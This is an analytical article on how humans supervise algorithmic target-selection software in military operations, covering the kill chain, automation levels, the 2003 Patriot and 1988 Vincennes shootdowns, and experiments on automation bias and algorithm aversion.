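# Human supervision of algorithmic target selection in remote military operations

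## What does the supervisor of a targeting system do, and how can the system fail?

Armed forces use software to search for targets, rank them and, in some weapons, attack them. In human supervision of algorithmic target selection, they assign a person, the supervisor, to watch this software and approve, correct or stop what it does. "Targeting system" here means any software that finds, classifies, ranks or selects targets, whether or not it also fires. A supervisor who also controls the vehicle or weapon is an operator.

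"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post quoted at the start of *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military decision software (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). A final human decision guards against a faulty system only if the human can tell that something is wrong, and the human is often far away. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that the operator of a remote system has sensory contact with it only through an interface. If a fault does not show on the screen, the operator needs another source of information to find it.

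### From finding a target to assessing the damage

US forces divide an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *JP 3-60* (2018), the Department of Defense's manual on targeting, describes the steps in detail.

In the find step, a satellite, aircraft or drone detects something that might be a target. Staff then pursue it, keep watching it, discard it or add it to the no-strike list, which records what forces may not attack. Software now does much of the searching. In the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, computer-vision programs mark missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in satellite images. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the marks reach the whole staff at once through the Maven Smart System, a US program that merges intelligence and proposes targets. *Building the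 Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how intelligence analysts review the images that the software highlights.

To fix a target, staff turn sensors on it, confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. To track it, they keep it in view. If they lose it, they probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again. Software helps by combining radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into one picture.

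Human review is heaviest in the target step. Staff check that the target meets the commander's criteria, that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no restriction protects the site. They estimate the harm to the surroundings and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the attack. Software is now used in this step too. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and proposed munitions. One expert told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such software may displace a large group of planners with different expertise, whose work had checks and balances built in (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

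In the engage step, the order goes to the unit that will fire. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven automatically sends fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. Under the US manual, staff keep checking the target's identity during the attack, so a doubt raised late can still affect it. They then assess whether the weapon struck and how much damage it did, and may recommend another strike. Klare reports that software can also read the damage reports and draw up new target lists within minutes. A mistaken assessment can therefore become input to the next round of targeting.

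How long this takes depends on the target. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, where staff have time to include the target in a plan, from dynamic targeting, where they identify it too late to do so. The standard planning cycle for US air strikes runs 72 hours. Against a fleeting target, an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may carry out the first five steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

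### Who acts if the supervisor does nothing?

A decision-support system recommends targets, and people decide whether to attack them. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Under the US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon that can do this without further input is autonomous even if an operator can override it. Puscas points out that software that uses machine learning to detect and identify a target is not an autonomous weapon if it presents the target to an operator who decides whether to attack, however sophisticated the detection.

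Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes writers for using "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for redrawing the distinction between these categories so that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. This has some merit, since a recommendation that nobody examines has much the same effect as a decision. But the existing distinction is still worth keeping because it determines what happens when the supervisor is slow, absent or confused.

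Engineers use a scale of automation levels to describe how work is divided between person and machine. At the low end, software only displays data. At successively higher levels, it suggests an action, acts only if a person agrees, acts unless a person objects, and finally acts without giving anyone the chance to object. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, proposed classifying weapons by similar levels of human supervision, partly to clarify who is responsible for what. A single system can operate at different levels for different tasks, such as searching images automatically but firing only with a person's approval.

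The two middle levels matter most here. Under management by consent, the system acts only if a person approves. In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. The system sent a message to a rocket launcher only after soldiers confirmed the choice, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

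Under management by exception, the system acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. This is usually used in air defense. A ship's defensive system might detect an incoming missile, select it and start a countdown to launch, during which the supervisor can cancel. Militaries accept this arrangement because it is fast. The Department of Defense's 2012 rules allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, but not to select human beings as targets.

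A supervisor who fails to respond therefore prevents an attack under consent but allows it under exception. Consent becomes less safe, however, if supervisors get into the habit of clicking "approve".

### What faults look like on the screen

A compromise is a fault that an adversary has caused by altering the system, its inputs or its communications, and a malfunction is a fault with any other cause. The US list of causes of failure in such weapons has included both since 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* quotes human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks from that list. In practice, a supervisor needs to know what each fault would look like.

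Stale or wrong input data may be the hardest failure to notice, because the software can still work perfectly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different commands holding separate copies. If new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, someone with an old copy can still send it forward for attack. The supervisor would see an ordinary entry with a name, coordinates and a priority. Checking it against the same outdated data would only confirm it, but a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the site might reveal the error.

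In a misclassification, the software puts the wrong label on what the sensor recorded, such as "launcher" on a lorry carrying pipes. The supervisor sees a box around an object, a label and perhaps a confidence score, just as with a correct detection. The score offers limited help because classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn. If the image is sharp enough, a trained analyst can examine the object itself instead of relying on the label, but a few grey pixels may show little detail.

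A program that works well in one place can work badly in conditions it wasn't built for. A classifier that learned to recognize tanks from pictures of European landscapes or winter scenes may fail in a desert, and one that learned from high-resolution images may fail when only coarse ones are available. The screen still shows the usual boxes and labels, but more of them are wrong or missing. Soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. But experienced users can notice such a decline because it forms a pattern over many images, which doesn't help them spot a single wrong label.

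Some software errors are obvious, such as a crash, a frozen map or a blank video window, and the supervisor knows to stop trusting the display. Others are hard to notice because the display still looks normal, as when a program mixes up two track numbers or shows an old position as current. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes military targeting software in the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. An error in the recommendation the supervisor sees may therefore have started several programs earlier.

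Some compromises are obvious, such as a jammed link and a dead video feed. But an adversary who wants the attack to go ahead against the wrong object, or wants a real threat to pass unnoticed, has good reason to keep the display normal. The supervisor may then see a plausible position, a plausible label and a green status light. A wrong label also looks the same whether poor training data or a deliberately altered image produced it, so the supervisor cannot tell the cause from the label alone.

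Automatic warnings would help, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that developers generally lack tools to detect AI failures as they occur or to alert operators when an output is more likely to be wrong. Operators therefore have to do much of this checking themselves.

### The errors supervisors make

A supervisor needs situation awareness to notice a fault. Puscas sets out the standard account, from the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Someone watching an air-defense display perceives a track with a speed and altitude, comprehends that it is following a civilian air route, and projects that it will pass overhead without attacking. This understanding makes a "hostile" label on the track look odd to a supervisor who might otherwise have only the label to go on.

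Researchers sort mistakes with automation into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a supervisor approves an attack on a lorry that the software mislabeled as a launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning, as when a supervisor overlooks an approaching missile that the software failed to flag. Automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, can lead to either error.

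Complacency is a related fault of attention in which the supervisor checks the automation too seldom because it has usually been right. A complacent supervisor might well reject a bad recommendation if they examined it properly, whereas a supervisor with automation bias may see the contrary evidence and give it too little weight. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because the record of an approval looks the same whether the supervisor examined the recommendation badly or not at all.

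Puscas reviews research showing that people in supervisory roles can't hold their attention steady for long. Telling them to concentrate therefore does not solve the problem. Puscas also describes what researchers call the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and to be able to take over when needed. A more reliable targeting system may therefore have fewer faults, but each remaining fault may be harder to catch.

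The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. A supervisor who has seen the software make one embarrassing mistake may start to overrule it when it is right. In missile defense, that could lead to the deaths of people the system is meant to protect. Distrust is therefore not a safe default, and how often supervisors reject the software's advice is a poor measure of how well they supervise.

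### Why 95% accuracy can mean no supervision at all

A better measure uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of real faults that the supervisor flags (a "hit" here does not mean a weapon striking its target). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the supervisor flags as faulty. How many hits and false alarms these rates produce depends on the base rate, the share of checked cases that contain a fault.

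Suppose a decision-support system produces 100 recommendations and 5 of them are wrong, a base rate of 5%. The numbers and the three supervisors in the table are invented.

| Supervisor | Wrong recommendations caught (of 5) | Sound recommendations rejected (of 95) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0% | 0% |
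| Checks each one, imperfectly | 4 | 19 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| Rejects everything | 5 | 95 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The supervisor who approves everything has the highest accuracy, with 95% of decisions correct, but catches no faults and allows five wrong attacks, just as automatic approval would. The supervisor who checks makes more mistakes in total but allows only one wrong attack. Whether preventing four more wrong attacks justifies 19 wrongly rejected recommendations depends on the consequences of a rejection. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, a wrong rejection may only mean taking another look, whereas if it is an incoming missile, the ship may be lost.

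Checking also discourages the supervisor, because only 4 of the 23 rejections concern a real fault. For base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of rejections that are justified is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), or about 17% here. If the system improves until only one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, and the supervisor's skill stays the same, the share falls to about 0.4%, or one in 250. A conscientious supervisor could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time.

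To calculate a hit rate, someone must also know which recommendations were wrong. In war, people may learn this late or never, so experimenters usually plant errors and count how many people find them.

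## What did the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns show about supervision?

Official inquiries into the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns recorded what supervisors saw, what they believed and how long they had to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system reported missiles. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while the ship's computers were recording accurate data about the flight.

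These crews were close to their weapons. The Patriot operators worked in the field with their units, and the Vincennes crew was aboard the ship that fired, so the cases are evidence about screens, time and trust but not about distance. The crews also believed that they or people near them were about to be hit, a fear that a supervisor on another continent would not share.

### Patriot's two modes

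John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years' experience with air-defense systems. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that Patriot can run in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception), which makes it an autonomous weapon system. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

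Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in airspace full of aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. When the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were advised not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for operators to direct each step of an interception. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war complacent about Patriot and then reduced its crews' experience and training.

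### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot interceptor hit a British Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard. The aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming directly at them. They sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defense, and they did.

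The symbol was wrong because the system's criteria were too broad. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was also one of the criteria, so a crew that took it as confirmation of the symbol would have counted the same evidence twice.

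The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not show in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The crew could have followed a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but only if they had known about the failure. This was a second supervision problem that night, because the crew saw nothing on their own display that gave them reason to act.

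The battery lacked other checks too. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment, though a dead power supply might have kept the aircraft from replying to that code as well. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft. It called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired without a human.

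It is less clear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence summary describes the crew as launching the missile and doesn't name a mode, while Hawley implies that batteries were generally in automatic. Either way, the crew accepted the classification. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

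US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The longer list is more useful because a wartime crew will eventually encounter an aircraft with a broken transponder.

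### The F/A-18

In response, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to check again before it fired. This in effect added a manual consent step to a system still set to management by exception.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley blames electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's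 seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been harmless. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, which Hawley thought was hindsight bias. The objection is fair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

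Accounts of the false track differ. According to Central Command, quoted in a news report held by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the coordination center above it then wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track. According to Hawley, the track did not correspond to any real object. A supervisor who suspects a wrong label can check it against the object's speed and height, but a ghost track comes with false measurements, so only another source of information would expose it. In both accounts, two levels of command accepted the track, which suggests that a second person adds little protection if both people depend on the same bad data.

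After this second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to intercept.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each of those missiles.

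At that base rate, even a very good classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose it recognized all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile (an invented rate). It would misidentify about eight friendly aircraft, so nearly half of its missile warnings would be false. Patriot had more chances for error than this example assumes, because up to about 60 batteries could each observe the same aircraft. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations. Two of Patriot's eleven actual engagements destroyed friendly aircraft.

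The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share enough data to form a common picture. Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks rather than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

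A general had already asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which served both airliners and fighters. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and can guide missiles against them. Aegis supplied the data, the crew decided what the aircraft was, and the captain turned the firing key. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs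 the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes.

The radar picked up the Airbus at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. About three minutes after takeoff, the supervisor reported a military transponder code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the Airbus on the screen, but the area the equipment queried did not move with it, so the equipment kept querying the airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a reply from there to the ship.

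From then on, most of the team treated the aircraft as an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. The ship's repeated warnings went unanswered. The captain had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. At about 15 miles, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. The ship fired when the aircraft was 10 miles away, and all 290 people aboard died.

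| | What the ship's computers recorded | What members of the crew reported or recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 12,950 feet at missile launch | A descent, with several recalling 6,000 to 8,000 feet near launch |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Increasing, to 445 knots |
| Transponder | Only code 6760, in the mode that civilian aircraft use | Code 1100, in a military mode, as well as a civilian code |
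| Type of aircraft | No automatic identification | F-14 |

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. A jammed gun forced the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and equipment onto the floor of the control room. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time, although smaller readouts on the consoles could.

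No one knows for certain why the crew reported a descent. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort data to fit it. Fogarty also thought that the operator might have confused range, which was falling, with altitude. *Machine Failing* describes a later reconstruction that attributes the error to a change of track number. The Airbus began as track 4474 and became 4131, and the old number was then given to a distant US Navy aircraft. Anyone who called up 4474 after that would have got the wrong aircraft's data. The official inquiry found no track mix-up on the data link between ships, but its timeline shows one operator selecting track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew reported a similar speed for the Airbus, though the match is weak evidence by itself.

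The officer advising the captain on air threats could have settled the question of altitude by checking the console directly in front of him. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, criticized him for passing on the descent reports without doing so. The officer explained that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Crist thought the last descent report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone would have changed the decision, given the unanswered warnings and the lack of time.

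### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the Vincennes shootdown to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The inquiry does not support that wording. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that humans still had to make that judgment. The ship's radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was.

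Aegis recorded the aircraft's climb, speed and transponder code. These were consistent with an airliner, but a person still had to draw that conclusion. The code was weak evidence because military aircraft can also transmit in the civilian mode, and Iranian ones had done so. The climb was better evidence. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information, which is a narrower claim than that the system had recognized an airliner.

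Algorithm aversion therefore seems the wrong name for the error. The crew had no automated advice to reject, and the officer who mattered most failed to look at the altitude reading rather than distrusting it. The crew even relied too readily on one piece of equipment when they attached a stray transponder reply to the wrong aircraft.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a machine's false classification, a commission error, while the Vincennes crew that shot down the Airbus let false human reports override correct data. Trusting the machine less would have been good advice for the Patriot crew but bad advice for the Vincennes crew. Both crews needed to know which readings were reliable and to check them against an independent source. Both also treated silence as a sign of hostility, although the Tornado's transponder was broken and the Airbus pilot, busy with takeoff and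 air traffic control, was probably not listening to the frequency that carried the warnings.

### Has automation emptied human control of meaning?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, see such accidents as part of a longer decline in human control. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defense systems and studied failures involving four, including Patriot and Aegis. They argue that as militaries handed more tasks to machines, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it. Operators now have little to do until an emergency, when they must judge a process too fast and complex to follow. Bode and Watts worry that militaries now accept this reduced role as normal and that it will become the standard for future autonomous weapons. They say control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know what is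 happening around them, and can question its output.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of the three conditions. The Vincennes is a weaker example, because people made the identification and the captain deliberately waited before firing. Its crew had little time because the ship was close to the airfield, which Crowe blamed on geography and not on Aegis. They also lacked attention to spare and a clear display of the aircraft's altitude.

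The main difficulty for the argument is speed. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that tries to deliberate over each one will let some through. Even Hawley, who is very critical of how the Army used Patriot, thinks such attacks require a high level of automation. Failing to intercept a missile can also be deadly, as in 1991, when a timing error in Patriot's software prevented it from intercepting a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

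But the need for speed justifies automatic fire during a heavy missile attack, and the Tornado was a single track on a night when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have saved it, though the same delay could have let a real anti-radiation missile reach the radar. Narrower classification criteria and a working data link would have helped without slowing the crew down. So the need for speed does not excuse the way the Army had set up and connected the battery.

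Bode and Watts make a stronger case about what operators need than about a decline in supervision. They picked their four case studies because something had gone wrong, and such cases can't show how often supervision works or whether crews with older, more manual systems made fewer mistakes. Some evidence supports their worry that accidents lead only to modest changes. After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. According to Hawley, similar errors still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

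## Do people accept wrong target recommendations?

Unlike accident inquiries, experiments can show how often people accept wrong recommendations. Several teams have run simulated targeting experiments since 2022, all with decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons.

Studies of this question seem to conflict, largely because they differed in what participants could see and what the researchers counted. In one pair of studies, most people abandoned their own judgment when a robot contradicted it. In another, Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine than when it came from a human.

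### When there is nothing to check the advice against

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 558 people to play the operator of an armed drone. In the laboratory, 135 students sat with a humanoid robot that was either physically present or projected at life size. The other 423 participants took part online. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

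In each of twelve rounds, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph had a symbol on it, a check mark for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had shown. The robot gave its own answer, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random and contradicted the participant in half the rounds. Participants didn't know this, and nobody told them during the task whether their answers were right.

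| | Students in the laboratory | Online participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identification correct when the robot had contradicted the first | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identification changed after a contradiction | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision to fire or withdraw went against the first identification after a contradiction | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to the rounds in which the robot contradicted the participant. When it agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. Over all twelve rounds, the loss was therefore about half as large, roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online participants, which is still large given that the advice contained no information.

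People who changed their answers after the robot contradicted them were often still unsure. Their confidence had started at about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answers, and the students who changed their answers were no more confident afterward. The robot's agreement was as random as its contradictions, but it raised confidence by about 16 points in both studies. In real targeting, software that repeats a supervisor's mistake could therefore make the supervisor more confident in that mistake.

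The robot's appearance made little difference. Some online participants worked with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box, which is much more like real targeting software than a humanoid is. They changed 65.1% of the identifications it contradicted, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid.

The task did not closely resemble real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. It tested memory for a symbol, and when the photograph reappeared, nothing in it could show whether the people there were enemies. The studies also had no group that received the same advice from a human, so they can't show that people overtrust machines in particular, since people who are unsure may defer to almost anyone. But they do show that a general warning offers little protection against wrong advice, because the robot had told participants that it was fallible and that the decisions were theirs.

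### When the evidence is on the screen

Kahn and colleagues asked participants to use a visual guide to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In each test round, they answered, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the five easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible for a careful participant to find the right answer without the advice.

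The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They reported that in the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, so the researchers concluded that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias.

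These percentages almost certainly cover every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, though the paper describes them as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. These are close to the paper's totals of 516 and 1,592.

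About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, would have come with wrong advice. The cadets followed it 20 times, or about 8% of the time. The paper's regression, which uses only trials with wrong advice, gives nearly the same rate for cadets, 8.3%, and a rate of 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and accuracy in practice. These figures are better to quote than 3.9% and 9.0%. The cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

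The aversion figure has a more serious problem. The researchers counted 229 cadet trials as rejections of correct advice, but only about 258 trials contained correct advice, which would mean the cadets rejected it nearly nine times in ten. That is hard to believe, because they had got 77% of the practice rounds right and must often have agreed with the advice from the start. The count probably includes every trial in which a cadet didn't change their answer, even when the AI had given the same answer.

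The 45% figure cannot show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that the two groups were equally averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Leaving an answer unchanged because the advice agrees with it is different from both.

The same problem may affect the 8.3% and 18.2%, though less severely. A participant whose first answer was wrong could not switch to that same answer, but the trial would still count toward the total. The civilians had been right in only 52% of the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so the gap between them and the cadets may be wider than the regression estimate.

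Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in a 2024 Australian experiment, described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each officer played the gunner of a remote weapon 500 meters away and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The gunner could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

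Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. Wrong labels did no measurable harm, but even where the trainees needed help, correct labels did not measurably improve their decisions. If the published coefficients come from a standard logistic model, they imply that in the sharper version of one scenario the trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means most of them shot someone holding a camera. The experiment was small enough to miss a moderate effect of the labels, but the labels clearly did not stop trainees from making this mistake.

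Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw, partly because the instructions said that the labels could be wrong. But the robot in the drone studies gave a similar warning, and most participants followed the robot anyway. The warning probably mattered less than the picture of the object that the gunners had in front of them.

### Does it help to know about AI?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the 702 civilians in the West Point comparison. They also measured each person's "AI background", a combination of factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience.

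People with the least background in AI leaned slightly toward aversion, over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little, and it leveled off among those with the most background. Kahn and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. A short introduction to AI could therefore make some supervisors more trusting without making them better at judging its advice. But very few of the 9,000 participants were close to expert, and only 25 answered both factual questions correctly.

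The cadets scored much higher on AI background than the young civilians, and 33 of the 236 answered both questions correctly. They were also more skeptical that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed, while the civilians clearly leaned toward agreement.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" as when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behavior as a sign of good calibration. Giving more weight to a better-tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other. A false assurance from the manufacturer or a commander could make attentive supervisors accept more mistakes.

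It isn't clear that AI knowledge caused the cadets' better results. In the regression, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the model took account of whether a participant was a cadet. The cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They had chosen a military career, they were better at the task in practice, and they took the survey in 2025 rather than 2022. Nobody assigned people at random to attend West Point, so the comparison can't separate its training from the kind of person who goes there. (Whether training against automation bias works is a separate question, taken up later.)

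General knowledge of AI may also be the wrong thing to measure. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to know that their particular system could mistake a descending aircraft for a missile, and someone could answer every question about machine learning correctly without knowing that.

### Do soldiers trust a machine less than an analyst?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, a far larger military sample than in the West Point and Australian experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

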